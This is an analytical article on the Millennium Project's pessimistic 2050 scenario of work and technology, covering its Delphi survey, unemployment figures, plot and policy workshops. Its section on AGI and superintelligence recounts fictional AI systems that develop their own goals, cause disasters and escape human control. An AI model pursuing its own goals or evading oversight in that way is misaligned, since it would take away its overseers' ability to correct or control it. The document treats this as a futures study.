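# "Political/Economic Turmoil – Future Despair": the Millennium Project's pessimistic scenario of work and technology in 2050

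## The study and its three scenarios

"Political/Economic Turmoil – Future Despair" is a short fictional history of the world up to 2050. In it, governments make no plans for the unemployment that artificial intelligence (AI) and related technologies cause, and a third of the global workforce ends up jobless or between jobs. By mid-century, nation-states share power with giant corporations, militias, terrorists and organised crime, and AI systems act outside anyone's control for reasons nobody understands.

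"Political/Economic Turmoil – Future Despair" is the second of three scenarios that the futurist Jerome Glenn wrote for the Millennium Project, the international think tank he directs. The full texts, about ten pages each, make up *Future Work/Technology 2050 Global Scenarios* (2018), and in each one a narrator looks back from 2050. The first scenario, "It's Complicated – A Mixed Bag", carries existing trends forward, and the third, "If Humans Were Free – The Self-Actualization Economy", is optimistic. In *Arbeit 2050*, a German companion paper to which Glenn contributed, Daheim and Wintermann note that scenarios are not forecasts, that other pictures of 2050 are conceivable, and that a bleak long-term future is fairly easy to imagine, while a hopeful one is harder.

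### The Millennium Project and the choice of 2050

Glenn and fellow futurist Theodore Gordon founded the Millennium Project in 1996, after what the organisation describes as a three-year feasibility study with the United Nations University, the Smithsonian Institution and other partners. It became independent in 2009. Futurists, scholars, business planners and officials volunteer their time, and much of the work is done through Nodes. A Node is a group of people and institutions, usually responsible for one country or region, that finds survey participants, translates questionnaires and does its own research. The organisation had 56 Nodes in 2015 and 65 in 2019, and its *Current Activities* page now gives 72.

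The scenarios come from a study that ran from 2014 to 2019 and began with a review of more than thirty earlier studies of the future of work. In the preface to the final report, The Millennium Project (2019), Glenn complains that these earlier studies tended to cover one industry in one country, usually looked less than twenty years ahead, and recommended little beyond creativity and better education in science and engineering. None mentioned synthetic biology, the engineering of living organisms, which Glenn thinks could matter to civilisation at least as much as the steam engine did.

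The study uses 2050 because a distant date lets an author go past the first effects of a technology to the second and third ones. For example, a robot replaces a driver, then the driver's town loses tax income, then the town's politics change. The date also leaves time for cultures and economic systems to adapt, which they can hardly do in ten years. But looking that far ahead adds uncertainty, and Daheim and Wintermann give that as the reason for writing several scenarios instead of one projection.

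### The 2015 survey

The Millennium Project gathered material using a Real-Time Delphi, an online version of the Delphi method that the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed in the late 1950s. In the original method, organisers put a questionnaire to a group of experts, show them the group's answers and ask again, over several rounds that can take months. Participants stay anonymous. Steiner's *Modifying the Delphi method with continuous real-time data analysis* explains that this reduces social pressure and the influence of dominant people.

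The real-time version replaces rounds with an online questionnaire that shows the group's numbers and comments as they come in, according to the Millennium Project. Experts see their own answers beside everyone else's and can revise or defend them as often as they like. Gordon, who pioneered the technique, described one of its first applications in *Energy forecasts using a “Roundless” approach to running a Delphi study* (2007) and found the results about as rich as those of the slower method with rounds. Experts who can see a running average may drift towards it, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had answered separately.

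The Nodes chose the participants for the 2015 survey, looking for leading experts in the relevant fields. Daheim and Wintermann's *2050* gives the number of participants as 298. The panel was lopsided for a survey about global unemployment. Europe supplied 37 percent of participants and North America 33 percent, while Africa and the Asia-Pacific region together supplied about a tenth, and men outnumbered women four to one. Participants could tick more than one occupation, and *2015-16 State of the Future*, by Rejeski, Bezold and Glenn, reports that 153 ticked futurist, 39 economist, and 27 AI or related computing. The number of countries is less certain. The final report gives over 300 people from more than 45 countries, whereas an earlier Millennium Project press release, *The Nature of Work will Change or the World Faces Massive Unemployment*, gives over 200 people from 50.

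The first question carried a condition. If social, political and economic systems stayed the same, and technological acceleration and globalisation continued, "what percent of the world do you estimate could be unemployed" in 2020, 2030, 2040 and 2050? The average answers were:

| Year | Average estimate of global unemployment |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 11% |
| 2030 | 16% |
| 2040 | 20% |
| 2050 | 24% |

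In their heading for the last figure, Daheim and Wintermann describe unemployment as increasing "by 24 Percent or more". This is wrong, or at least misleading, because 24 percent is the expected unemployment rate, not the increase. The panel was asked for the rate, the chart plots rates, and the text gives a starting rate of about 6 percent at the time of the survey. The panel therefore expected the rate to rise by about 18 percentage points, or to quadruple.

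The averages come from 279 responses, according to Extrapolations' *Unemployment Rates to 2050*, and individual answers varied widely. Some respondents expected 50 percent unemployment by 2050, or even "nearly total unemployment". The North Americans averaged 26 percent and the Europeans 21. Participants with little forecasting experience averaged 21 percent for 2050 and the more experienced ones 27, and people who knew more about AI also gave higher estimates. Daheim and Wintermann take this to mean that better-informed respondents expected more unemployment. They may be right, but the participants rated their own expertise, and people who expect AI to change everything are also more likely to make a career of studying it.

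Later statements of the result gave higher figures. The launch slides of Rejeski and colleagues present "25-50% unemployment" in 2050 as the business-as-usual forecast, a range that begins just above the panel's average. The 2019 executive summary of the final report states that "a growing body" of AI experts believed half the world could be unemployed by 2050 if nothing changed, which is about double the panel's average.

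The condition behind the estimate matters more than the exact number, though. The panel was estimating what happens if social systems and the organisation of work don't change, which is very nearly the premise of the despair scenario. Daheim and Wintermann point out that the outlook could become much more positive if these changed.

The scenario's pessimism also appears in participants' comments. One foresaw "widespread political instability and civil war in most countries", and a sizeable group thought industrialised countries would probably go through massive unrest before their governments took consistent action. Hardly anyone named a national government, the European Union or the United Nations as a likely source of solutions. The only specific remedy that came up repeatedly was a basic income, a regular state payment to everyone whether or not they work. Just under 60 percent called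 it absolutely necessary or very important by 2050 (107 of the 182 ratings listed on the launch slides).

### From answers to three drafts

The survey also asked which themes and contrasts the scenarios should follow. Glenn then wrote three drafts. The Millennium Project's *Three Alternative Scenarios of Work/Technology 2050* (2016), a version dated 10 June, went to Node chairs and planning workshops with a request for feedback. Futurists and other experts criticised each draft in its own Real-Time Delphi.

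The final report, The Millennium Project's *Work/Technology 2050* (2019), gives a total of over 450 reviewers across the three questionnaires. A Millennium Project press release gives "several hundred" for each draft, which fits that total only if many people reviewed more than one. In a pre-publication draft of the report, the same 450 cover four questionnaires, apparently including the original survey. The introduction and executive summary give the size of the review but not what the reviewers objected to or what Glenn changed, so a reader cannot tell from those pages whether a given detail of the despair scenario came from the panel or from its author.

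The prominence of synthetic biology in the scenarios suggests that their author, Glenn, relied a good deal on his own views. When asked which factors would drive technological unemployment (the loss of jobs to machines without new work to replace them), the panel gave robotics 7.5 out of 10, AI 6.8 and synthetic biology 4.7, the lowest score. The launch slides attribute this low score to "little understanding" of the field. Yet synthetic biology appears in all three finished scenarios. It creates a major new industry in the mixed-bag world, cuts medical costs in the self-actualization world and is used by terrorists in the despair world. Glenn may well be right about its importance, but the survey gives his view little support.

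### What the study means by AI, and why this time might differ

Glenn argues that most discussions of AI and work lump together kinds of AI as different as the fax machine and the internet. He distinguishes three kinds.

Artificial narrow intelligence (ANI) serves a single purpose, as do IBM's question-answering system Watson and Google's search engine. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) can learn, reason and adapt across many conditions and purposes, somewhat as people do. In the scenarios, it also rewrites its own code using feedback from sensors, data and people. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) goes beyond AGI by setting its own goals and exceeding human understanding, and in the scenarios it is something like a new species. The border between AGI and ASI is loose, and in both the mixed-bag and the despair scenario it begins to blur when AI characters in computer games develop their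 own goals.

Another term coined in the study is Next Technologies (NT), which covers AI, robotics, synthetic biology, 3D printing, nanotechnology, drones, virtual reality, blockchain, quantum computing and several more. It also includes their combined effects, which Glenn cares about most.

Earlier technological revolutions created more jobs than they destroyed, as he accepts. His preface gives seven reasons why this one might not:

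1. Technological change is accelerating.
2. The Next Technologies are global, and they strengthen one another.
3. The internet lets a technology reach the whole world at once, with fewer errors on the way.
4. Databases and protocols follow common standards.
5. There are few pauses in which people and cultures could adjust.
6. Billions of people in relatively free markets can start something new themselves.
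7. Machines can learn how a person does a job and then do it better.

Most of the seven reasons concern speed. They explain why an upheaval could be abrupt and why retraining might lag behind it, but a fast transition can still end with plenty of work for everyone. The sixth could also reduce unemployment, since people who can start something new can employ themselves. Only the seventh concerns how displaced workers found work in the past, by moving to tasks that machines could not do. If machines can learn those tasks too, displaced workers may have no other tasks to move to. Even then, mass unemployment doesn't necessarily follow. In Glenn's own mixed-bag scenario, all seven conditions hold, and new kinds of work still make up for the work lost.

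### Three versions of 2050

Each scenario divides the same global workforce of 6 billion.

| 2050 workforce, in billions | Employed | Self-employed | Informal economy | Unemployed or in transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed bag | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Despair | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Self-actualization | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

These are round numbers for a story, and Glenn shows no calculation behind them. The survey panel's average estimate of 24 percent would put about 1.4 billion people out of work, somewhat above the mixed-bag figure and well below the despair scenario's 2 billion. The despair scenario is still milder than the executive summary's "half the world".

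In the table, the best and worst scenarios both have 1 billion employees, so Glenn does not imagine that good policy saves the ordinary job. The scenarios differ in what happens to another 2 billion people. In the best, they are self-employed. In the worst, half are unemployed and half work in the informal economy, outside registered, taxed and legally protected work. Part of that difference is institutional. Someone who sells designs online counts as self-employed if they have a legal contract, a tax number and a basic income to fall back on, but without these the same work is part of the informal economy.

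The mixed-bag and self-actualization scenarios are more alike than their titles suggest. In both, 4 billion people work for an employer or for themselves, compared with about 3 billion in employment in the early 21st century. The scenarios differ in one way that the last column does not show, since the billion people "in transition" in the self-actualization scenario are all moving into self-employment.

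Technology explains little of the contrast between the three scenarios, because it is largely the same in all of them. AGI arrives in the 2030s in each. All three have driverless trucks, which a few truck drivers have invested in, and all three set up the International Science and Technology Organization (ISTO), a fictional online body that pools knowledge about new technologies and their risks. ISTO works in two of the scenarios and falls to cyberwarfare in the third. Daheim and Wintermann confirm that all three assume technology will change rapidly, and faster than many people expect. Some of the 2015 panel doubted that self-learning AI would appear before 2050, but none of the scenarios covers that possibility.

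The three scenarios diverge depending on how well governments prepare. In the despair scenario, they fail to anticipate AGI and have no strategy when unemployment climbs. In the self-actualization scenario, they anticipate AGI, and leaders study how to pay for mass unemployment even though they are unsure whether new technologies will destroy more jobs than they create. A campaign to stop AGI research fails in that scenario, but it frightens developers into cooperating, and the ASI that follows works with humanity. In the mixed-bag scenario, governments take some of these steps but not others.

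In both of the better scenarios, that preparation leads to basic income. It is too expensive nearly everywhere in the 2020s but becomes affordable by the mid-2030s, because the Next Technologies have cut the cost of living and raised state revenue. In the mixed-bag scenario, Finland and Switzerland manage it early, while other countries that try it have to cut payments during recessions. In the self-actualization scenario, the United States Congress rejects a bill in 2025 that would have paid each person $20,000 a year, at a cost about equal to the whole federal budget, and passes another in the early 2030s. In the despair scenario, no guaranteed income is in place when people need one.

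Glenn gives a breakdown of how the countries in the self-actualization scenario pay for it, on average:

| Source of new money | Share of the cost |
|---|---|
| Closing tax havens | 20% |
| Value-added tax | 12% |
| Carbon and other pollution taxes | 11% |
| Tax on great wealth from new technologies | 11% |
| Licensing and taxing robots | 11% |
| Leases and taxes on national resources | 10% |
| Tax on international financial transfers | 9% |
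| Universal minimum corporate tax | 9% |
| State-owned shares in corporations | 7% |

The exact percentages are part of the scenario's fiction. Most of these items were already on the 2015 launch slides, but without percentages, and the same slides described plausible cash-flow projections for a basic income as "missing". The largest item also requires almost every country to cooperate against tax havens, which would be difficult. Carbon tax revenue is meant to shrink, and elsewhere in the scenario these taxes are "nearly negligible" by 2050 because clean energy has largely replaced fossil fuels.

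Glenn gives unions and artists larger roles than one might expect. In the mixed-bag scenario, unions help lead an "Augment Movement" that gets engineers to design machines that assist workers. They also run databases of future jobs and give members whose work is about to disappear first choice of retraining. In the self-actualization scenario, a union sets up the exchange through which truck drivers buy into robot trucks and manage their schedules. In the despair scenario, unions can only join protest coalitions and demand jobs or an income.

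In the two better scenarios, artists and media companies make songs, games and virtual-reality operas that help people imagine life without an employer. Advertisers in the self-actualization scenario also put messages about the new culture into their commercials. The narrator approves of this, though others might call it propaganda. In the despair scenario, the arts either distract the public or denounce current conditions, and no one prepares people for the change.

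The scenarios differ in so many ways that comparing them cannot show which difference matters most. A basic income without the cultural campaign, or foresight without cooperation on AGI, might lead to a very different outcome. Glenn more or less admits this at the end of the self-actualization scenario, where people in 2050 disagree about whether technology, human development or policy deserves the credit, and the narrator credits all three.

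The middle, mixed-bag scenario is not safe either. Erwin, in the Association of Professional Futurists' *Additional Reading*, describes it as much like today, but intensified, and the official summary calls it business as usual. About a billion people have never adjusted to the new economy, and drugs and "cyber addiction" take up much of their time. Terrorists with engineered organisms have killed at least 25 million people over twenty years. That is far fewer than the 125 million killed by a single attack in the despair scenario, but Glenn included these deaths in the scenario where existing trends simply continue.

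## What the scenario assumes and what happens in it

In the Millennium Project's full text of the despair scenario, the narrator begins by blaming political leaders of the early 21st century, who were too busy with short-term conflicts to see how quickly AI, robotics, 3D printing and synthetic biology would make one business after another obsolete. The narrator also blames economists and lawyers who knew little about the technology and crowded out the people who did, and corporate lobbyists who protected short-term profits.

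### The assumptions

Glenn assumes that politics and business both reward short-term thinking. Politicians gain little from long-range plans, and shareholders want quick returns, which companies get by using technology to cut labour costs. He also assumes gridlock. The narrator lists ten conflicts, including progressives against conservatives, Sunni against Shia, and technologically "augmented" people against unaugmented "naturals", and concludes that by the 2020s "intelligent discourse about economic policy was dead". Capital and technology earn far better returns than labour, so wealth concentrates and economies grow without adding jobs. There is no guaranteed income, and the new technologies destroy more kinds of work than they create.

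Glenn regards much of the economic part as a description of the present. The executive summary of the final report, The Millennium Project (2019), lists concentrated wealth, jobless growth and better returns on capital than on labour among the things the world already knows about. The political assumptions and the claim about lost work set the despair scenario apart.

That claim has little support, because the narrator infers it from the fall in the number of employed and self-employed people, which is based on Glenn's own round numbers. Another 2 billion people in the story work informally, so the technologies may have destroyed secure jobs more than work itself.

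Governments in the scenario don't see AGI coming, but their leaders know about inequality and jobless growth by the mid-2010s, and repeated financial crises later push governments into a serious assessment of the Next Technologies. Each new set of leaders then ignores the strategies of the last, a problem that a better forecast would not have solved.

### The plot by date

Glenn arranges the text by theme and leaves many events undated, but it contains enough dates to put the main ones in order.

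In the early 2020s, average world unemployment passes 15–20 percent. Unions, Occupy protesters, environmentalists, feminists and others form coalitions in major cities to demand jobs or a guaranteed income. Governments start public works programmes, which make little difference. Terrorists use the first dirty bombs, which scatter radioactive material. Later in the decade, internet-connected glasses and clothing become so cheap that employers and insurers give them away, and remote villages gain online schooling, medicine and work. The same technology makes more people capable of doing great harm.

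From the late 2020s, 3D printers, robots and synthetic biology let companies make goods close to their customers. Factories in Asia and Africa that had competed through low wages lose that advantage because machines can do the work anywhere. Export income falls, unemployment rises, and the places with the most young people become the least stable.

In the scenario, AGI arrives in the 2030s and unemployment soars. Many unemployed people leave the cities for high-tech subsistence farming. They print much of what they need and live disconnected from the electric grid, but still look for income online. Criminal groups set up dummy companies to hire game programmers, then adapt the financial games they write to steal assets and rig elections. In 2035 a lone attacker known as the Son of Noah uses synthetic biology to kill over 125 million people. In the 2040s, organised crime develops and sells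 nanotech armies, though the narrator doesn't describe them.

By 2050 many countries have welcomed martial law and suspended civil rights. Large corporations employ large numbers of mercenaries, and many have moved to small islands and ocean habitats. Organised crime accounts for more than 15 percent of the world economy and buys government decisions daily. In China, warlords have filled the gap left by a weakened central government. Nationalist victories have nearly destroyed the European Union. Half of all major military research budgets go on AI. Many people spend their time in free virtual-reality social media, nicknamed "cyber heroin", which keeps them away from revolutionary movements.

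The scenario's dates for the unemployment crisis are not very consistent. Unemployment reaches 15–20 percent several years before technology begins to wipe out businesses "dramatically" in the late 2020s and early 2030s. The 2015 survey panel, on average, did not expect such rates until about 2030 or later. In Emerj's *Three Scenarios for the Future of Work in an AI Economy*, Glenn says the world hits a "brick wall" of massive unemployment in 2030, which agrees with the later date.

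Perhaps there are two waves, an ordinary slump followed by technological unemployment. The text allows this reading but doesn't explain what caused the first wave. Two waves would also make it harder to believe that governments were caught by surprise, since years of mass unemployment and protest would have warned them. And if about a fifth of the workforce is already jobless in the early 2020s, the third that is jobless or between jobs in 2050 is less than double that share, which is a slow rise over nearly thirty years.

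### How lost wages turn into failing states

In the scenario, employers replace people with robots and AI because the machines work around the clock without salaries, holidays or pensions. People who lose their wages buy less. Companies that sell less have less reason to innovate or hire, so more people lose income and recessions keep returning.

Falling wages and sales also reduce tax income, a step Glenn mentions in the mixed-bag scenario but only implies in the despair one. Governments, even in rich regions, then go from one financial crisis to the next and can't fully pay for health care, pensions and infrastructure repairs. The last step is disorder because, as the narrator explains, places are generally more stable where governments reliably provide basic services.

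In the mixed-bag scenario, the narrator suggests that weak demand may have slowed automation, because unemployed people could not buy much of what the machines produced. This lets people keep jobs they would otherwise have lost. Weak demand also slows the spread of technology in the despair scenario, but the jobs don't come back.

A company with falling sales might put off buying robots, or it might buy them sooner to cut costs. Total demand need not fall if owners spend the money they save on wages, or lower their prices so that customers have more to spend elsewhere. The downward spiral continues only if the money piles up with people who don't spend it, which is why Glenn's assumption about concentrated wealth matters.

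Governments could still interrupt the spiral by taxing those gains and paying them out to people who would spend them. They do roughly that in the self-actualization scenario, but gridlock prevents it in the despair scenario. The economic collapse therefore depends on the political assumptions as well as the machines.

### The massacre and the Neo-Luddites

Autonomous robot weapons kill thousands of unemployed demonstrators simultaneously in New York, Mumbai, Tokyo, Kinshasa, Cairo and Shanghai. Glenn gives no date, and the narrator never explains who controlled the weapons. The killings could have been a coordinated crackdown, the work of hackers or a fault in shared software. It's odd that nobody in 2050 seems to know or care which of these very different events occurred.

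Mobs respond by burning robot factories and AI laboratories. The massacre also turns the Neo-Luddites into a mass movement. (The original Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s.) Unemployed people already resent the machines that took their jobs, and now machines have killed people who were protesting the job losses. Others who would normally support advanced technology join because its abuse horrifies them.

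An alliance of anarchists, terrorists and organised criminals then hacks robot transport, health care systems and the "Internet of Things", the network of everyday devices. The attacks help anti-science and Neo-Luddite politicians take over some major countries and nearly a third of UN organisations. When businesses and universities try to work around these politicians, ignorant regulation and riots by unemployed Neo-Luddites stop them. This amounts to a second loop, where abuse of technology brings to power people even less able to govern it.

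The Son of Noah is a breakaway Neo-Luddite, although he uses one of the most advanced technologies available. He thinks the world has become so wicked that it needs a fresh start, as in the biblical Flood. Glenn connects him to unemployment only through the movement he left.

The character predates the unemployment story. He appears in The Millennium Project's *Science and Technology 2025 Global Scenarios* (2012), which reprints four scenarios from 2003. In one of them, "The World Wakes Up", an attacker who calls himself the Agent of God kills 25 million people in 2021 with a modified virus, and the shock finally leads governments to impose real controls. The Son of Noah later tries to get samples of a mutated Ebola virus from a sealed-off area. Villagers tell soldiers about a stranger asking for a bus ticket there, and he is soon arrested.

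In the despair scenario he succeeds and kills five times as many people as the Agent of God, but the world still doesn't wake up to the danger. The narrator spends only a few sentences on the attack, which would be among the deadliest events in history, and mentions no effect on the economy or the workforce. The attack's clearest consequence is that the hackers and artists who oppose the anti-science movement gain a recruiting slogan, "Never Again".

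### Why ISTO fails

ISTO also comes from "The World Wakes Up", and Glenn reuses much of the wording. After several biotech accidents and failures of the AI that controls drone traffic, governments bring together eminent experts chosen through national academies, scientific unions, interest groups and private laboratories. The experts write guidelines, draft treaties and a charter, and each part they agree on is then discussed around the world. Treaties then give ISTO some regulatory power alongside the UN Security Council. The Council authorises intervention to end certain research in genetic modification, nanoweapons and particle physics, and countries with poor security accept its advisers.

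The main idea is that ISTO would regulate through "information power", influencing people by making information about research widely available. Law can't keep up with technology, and outdated rules push controversial research underground. In the 2003 scenarios, academies, universities and companies keep the databases current, and anyone can see who is doing dangerous work, which affects researchers' funding, jobs and publications. Companies that follow ISTO's rules pay less for insurance and get protection from liability claims.

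All of these incentives depend on people trusting the information. In the despair scenario, ISTO's online systems become a battlefield for cyber and information warfare, and nobody can trust them any longer. If attackers can plant false entries, an insurer or university has no reason to act on a warning about a laboratory or on a clean record, since either may be forged.

The system's structure was arguably part of the problem, although the narrator considers it well structured and finds its failure "very depressing". An online regulator in a world full of cyberwarfare needs strong protection against tampering, and the narrator mentions none.

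ISTO's creation is also hard to reconcile with the gridlock, because it requires governments that can't discuss economic policy intelligently to agree on treaties that let the Security Council shut down whole lines of research. They do so after a series of accidents, whereas in "The World Wakes Up" the murder of 25 million people pushes better governments into the same agreement.

In *SFF Org funding long form*, an application to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Glenn (2021) still included ISTO among possible models for governing AGI and traced it to a study connected with the US Department of Energy's Office of Science. He proposed to write scenarios of success, mixed results and loss of control for each model.

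### AGI and superintelligence

AGI takes people's jobs and also causes problems unrelated to employment. Software experts recommend off-switches, but so many developers are working so quickly that they put few safeguards in place. Developers also hardly cooperate on the "initial conditions" for AGI, which seem to mean the goals and limits it starts with. As a result, AGI picks up human selfishness along with human kindness. Some computer-game characters develop their own goals and cause a few disasters before governments, companies and volunteer hackers contain them.

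Other AGIs evolve into ASI, which exists in cyberspace beyond human control. Governments, businesses and academics had expected this and created a United Cyber Command to deal with it, but all its known efforts have failed. Elsewhere, however, the narrator thinks the volunteer hackers may be about to work out how to manage relations with ASI.

Nobody in 2050 fully understands what ASI is doing. People infer that it exists from events they can't otherwise explain. Some have taken up a new religion, Techno-Animism, which resembles ancient polytheism but has many ASIs in place of the gods. Some of these ASIs help humans and others harm them. The narrator wonders whether the helpful and harmful ASIs will eventually fight a war that humans won't understand.

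ASI does not cause the breakdown. By the time it appears, mass unemployment has weakened governments, and criminals have used AI to steal money and elections. ASI adds a feeling of helplessness, because machines have become so much more intelligent than humans that many people no longer expect to understand their world.

In later statements, Glenn has treated control of AGI as essential to any good outcome. In Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Essays Part II*, he says the self-actualization economy depends on having effective national licensing and global governance in place before AGI is released on the internet. The University of Turku quotes his warning that forms of ASI could emerge "beyond our control and not to our liking" unless the UN gets a convention and an agency for AGI right.

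### Which disasters follow from unemployment?

Lost work causes only some of the problems in the scenario, although Glenn's title for the study is about work. The middle column below gives the causes in the story, and the last column is a judgement about whether jobs or a basic income would have helped.

| Disaster | Cause in the story | Would secure incomes have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Protests and urban riots | Lost jobs, later also hostility to technology | Mostly |
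| Unpaid pensions, health care and repairs | Weak economies and ageing populations | Partly |
| Massacre of demonstrators | Mass protest and autonomous weapons | Probably, but the weapons would still exist |
| Rise of organised crime | Weak governments, AI-assisted theft and election fraud | Partly |
| Martial law | Civil disorder and the threat of dirty bombs | Partly |
| Mass migration | Too few jobs, drought, famine and seawater on farmland | Partly |
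| The 2035 attack | One person's religious beliefs and access to synthetic biology | Probably not |
| Climate damage | Global warming | No |
| AGI and ASI beyond control | Fast development with few safeguards | No |

Short-sighted politics connects these disasters better than unemployment does. Governments that fail to prepare for lost jobs also fail to prepare for AGI or agree on a strategy against organised crime. This makes the scenario more coherent, but its problems harder to fix. A basic income might reduce unrest, but it would do nothing about game characters with their own goals and probably wouldn't stop the Son of Noah.

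The climate figures also fit poorly with the economic plot. Atmospheric carbon dioxide reaches 700 parts per million in 2050, a very steep rise from about 400 when Glenn wrote the scenario. But the world economy has been weak for decades, people buy less, and local production has replaced much of international trade. These changes should reduce emissions. Perhaps governments did nothing to replace fossil fuels, but Glenn doesn't explain where so much carbon came from.

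### What still works

National governments have become nearly irrelevant, but city governments have become more powerful. International associations of mayors do much of the practical governing. Organised crime has infiltrated these associations too, yet they still keep urban infrastructure running. They also police protests and revolutionary movements.

The volunteer hackers are called A-HATs, short for ad hoc hackathons, and grew out of the loose hacker collective Anonymous. They contain rogue AGI, help governments reduce the threat of dirty bombs, and make games, music and virtual-reality programmes to counter the anti-science movement. The narrator admires them but thinks they can only stop things from getting worse.

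Unemployed people have online barter exchanges, alternative currencies and maker hubs, which are community workshops with 3D printers. The wider sharing economy keeps many others from despair, but it never becomes dominant because nobody can control its quality, and thieves and hackers prey on it. Technology has also made lives longer and solved many problems in health and agriculture. Too few people use the excellent online education available.

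There are also rumours that some political, business and AI leaders are quietly building a new system of government. It would combine AGI with a "TransInstitution", a body whose members come from governments, companies, universities, charities and the UN. The narrator doesn't know whether the rumours are true, or how such a body would get along with ASI.

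## The national workshops and the actions they proposed, 2016–2019

The national workshops started from the draft scenarios of June 2016. People in each country would read the scenarios and work out what their own governments, employers, schools and artists should do about them. They had to decide only what would help if the world started to move toward the despair scenario, not whether that scenario was likely.

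### Changes to the text after 2016

The draft was already close to the final version. In its work plan, the Millennium Project put the expert reviews at step four of eight and said it was now on step five, so most of the experts' criticism had presumably arrived. Most sentences of the despair scenario are the same in the 2019 text. The main differences are small:

| Detail | June 2016 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
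| World unemployment in the early 2020s | Passes 15% | Passes 15–20% |
| Cities where robot weapons massacre demonstrators | New York, Tokyo, Shanghai | The same three, plus Mumbai, Kinshasa and Cairo |
| Carbon dioxide in the air in 2050 | 750 parts per million | 700 parts per million |
| Forces that dominate world affairs | Social strife, cybercrime, terrorism, organised crime | The same, plus corporate militias |

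Companies in the 2016 draft already hired "legions of mercenaries", so the militias are mostly a new name for the same thing. Along with the lower carbon figure, Glenn added climatologists' warning that 900–1,000 parts per million would set off a runaway greenhouse effect. He also changed how AGI arrives. In the 2016 draft narrow AI evolves into AGI, but in the 2019 version narrow AI builds more narrow AI while AGI develops in parallel.

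The workforce figures, the 2035 attack and the failure of ISTO did not change. Glenn made a bigger change to the mixed-bag scenario, where he raised the number of people killed by bioterrorists over twenty years from over 2 million to at least 25 million. In the self-actualization scenario, the funding sources for basic income had added up to only 99 percent, so he raised the share from robot taxes by one percentage point.

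### Where the workshops took place

According to the pre-publication draft of the Millennium Project's final report, the workshops differed slightly, but most had five discussion groups: education and learning; government and governance; business and labour; science and technology; and culture, arts and media.

Published totals for the host countries range from 17 to 29. The pre-publication draft gives 17, 18 and 20 in different places, but its list contains 19 countries and the Foresight Europe Network, which includes the Millennium Project's European Nodes. A map in Daheim and Wintermann adds Australia, which would make 20, though the draft lists Australia as still planning or exploring a workshop. The figure of 29 comes from a Millennium Project press release, *STEM Education is Not Enough to Address the Future of Work*. It is very unlikely to be right, because the same release gives a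 total of 30 workshops and at least eight countries held two or more.

Nine of the 19 countries are in Europe and six in Latin America. The others are the United States, Israel, South Korea and South Africa. China, India, Kenya and Pakistan were still planning or considering workshops. People from China and the low-wage countries of Asia and Africa, which suffer some of the worst effects in the despair scenario, therefore had little part in proposing remedies.

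By January 2017, The Millennium Project's *Future Work/Technology Scenarios, Workshops, and Strategies* (2017) already gave a distilled list of more than 90 strategies, about as many as experts eventually rated. Later workshops, including the two described below, may have changed the list's contents but hardly made it longer.

### Berlin, July 2017

The German Node held a workshop at the Free University of Berlin on 15 July 2017. It used only the two extreme scenarios, despair and self-actualization (Daheim and Schoon, *The Future of Work 2050*, 2017). Eight groups of six to eight people, each with a facilitator, discussed science, education, politics, the economy and society. The list of participants has only 32 names, so either it is incomplete or some people sat in more than one group. Many of those listed were students, academics or foresight consultants. The list also includes journalists,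 theatre people and a manager from Commerzbank, but no one identified as a politician or trade unionist.

The groups had three main questions:

- What must happen for the scenarios to come about?
- What do the people and institutions involved need to do to bring them about or stop them?
- Which events could occur along the way?

Daheim and Schoon pool the answers for both scenarios, so it's hard to tell which ones the despair scenario prompted. Some seem to respond to it. Participants wanted governments to start a debate about an unconditional basic income, direct taxes towards disadvantaged people and regulate finance, especially property bubbles. They thought people would need more opportunities for social activity if automation caused high unemployment. They described "combats" between academics and politicians over what is right, which resembles the gap between politics and knowledge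 in the despair scenario. Other answers seem closer to the self-actualization scenario. In these, freelancing becomes the basic model of work, job applications no longer need certificates, and institutional education may be a relic by about 2040.

Participants across the groups also thought that change would need a crisis to set it off. A crisis may be necessary, but Glenn's despair scenario gives little reason to think it would be enough. Neither the scenario's financial crises nor the 2035 attack leads to lasting reform, and each crisis leaves governments weaker.

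Some of the experts who later rated the actions had similar doubts. One commented that countries would accept rules for synthetic biology only after a clear danger or a worldwide disaster with an obvious culprit, and that organised interests might weaken the rules even then.

### Turku, June 2017

A month before the Berlin workshop, the Foresight Europe Network ran one at a futures conference in Turku, Finland. This is probably the European workshop on the 2019 list. In *Neo-Carbon Energy & The Millennium Project*, Heinonen and Zavialova (2017) report that the workshop had five tables, one each for the Czech Republic, Finland, Germany, Poland and Spain, and that participants formed new groups for each of three rounds.

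The Finnish table started from its own positive vision instead of the despair scenario. Sirkka Heinonen, who chaired the Helsinki Node and led the table, presented seven themes of "peer-to-peer work" in 2050 from a Finnish research project on renewable energy. In each round, participants voted for one theme to develop, and three or four votes were enough to win. The winning themes were an "age of empathy", a "human revolution" that follows the robot revolution, and companies where people manage themselves and work creatively.

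The participants proposed national road maps for robotisation, legal rights for robots, global governance to reduce inequality, and education in conflict management. One idea was for people to own robots that would earn them an income in old age. Truck drivers do something similar in Glenn's scenarios when they invest in driverless trucks.

The age of empathy assumes that automation already pays for a universal income, so the group that chose it started with a solution to the problem that governments fail to solve in the despair scenario. The vision also included a darker theme, in which cultural inequality persists and religious fanaticism attracts people who feel insecure, but participants did not choose it in any of the three rounds.

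Heinonen defended the emphasis on hope in a reply to Daheim's keynote at the same conference. She agreed that the future of work needs positive narratives, and thought people should tackle the well-known threats rather than complain about them. That's reasonable, but a group that skips the threats is unlikely to work out how a country with mass unemployment and a gridlocked parliament would adopt a basic income.

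### From 250 suggestions to 93 ratings

The workshops produced over 250 suggestions, which the Millennium Project condensed into 93 actions. (Parts of the draft give the number as 94, but the five lists total 93.) In the second half of 2018, five expert panels, one for each discussion topic, rated how effective each action could be by 2050 and how feasible it was, and suggested 118 more actions. Daheim and Wintermann count 781 participations, or about 155 per panel, though some people may have joined more than one. On average, 36 percent of participants came from academia and 8 percent from politics, and only 4 percent were from Africa.

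Several actions answer particular failures in the despair scenario. These are the scores out of 10 from the government panel:

| Failure in the despair scenario | Proposed action | Effectiveness | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders don't see how fast technology is moving | A national agency for technology forecasting and assessment, as independent as possible | 7.12 | 6.51 |
| AGI develops with few safeguards | International standards for narrow and general AI, with a system to enforce them | 6.72 | 5.62 |
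| Organised crime buys government decisions | A global strategy against organised crime | 6.71 | 5.69 |
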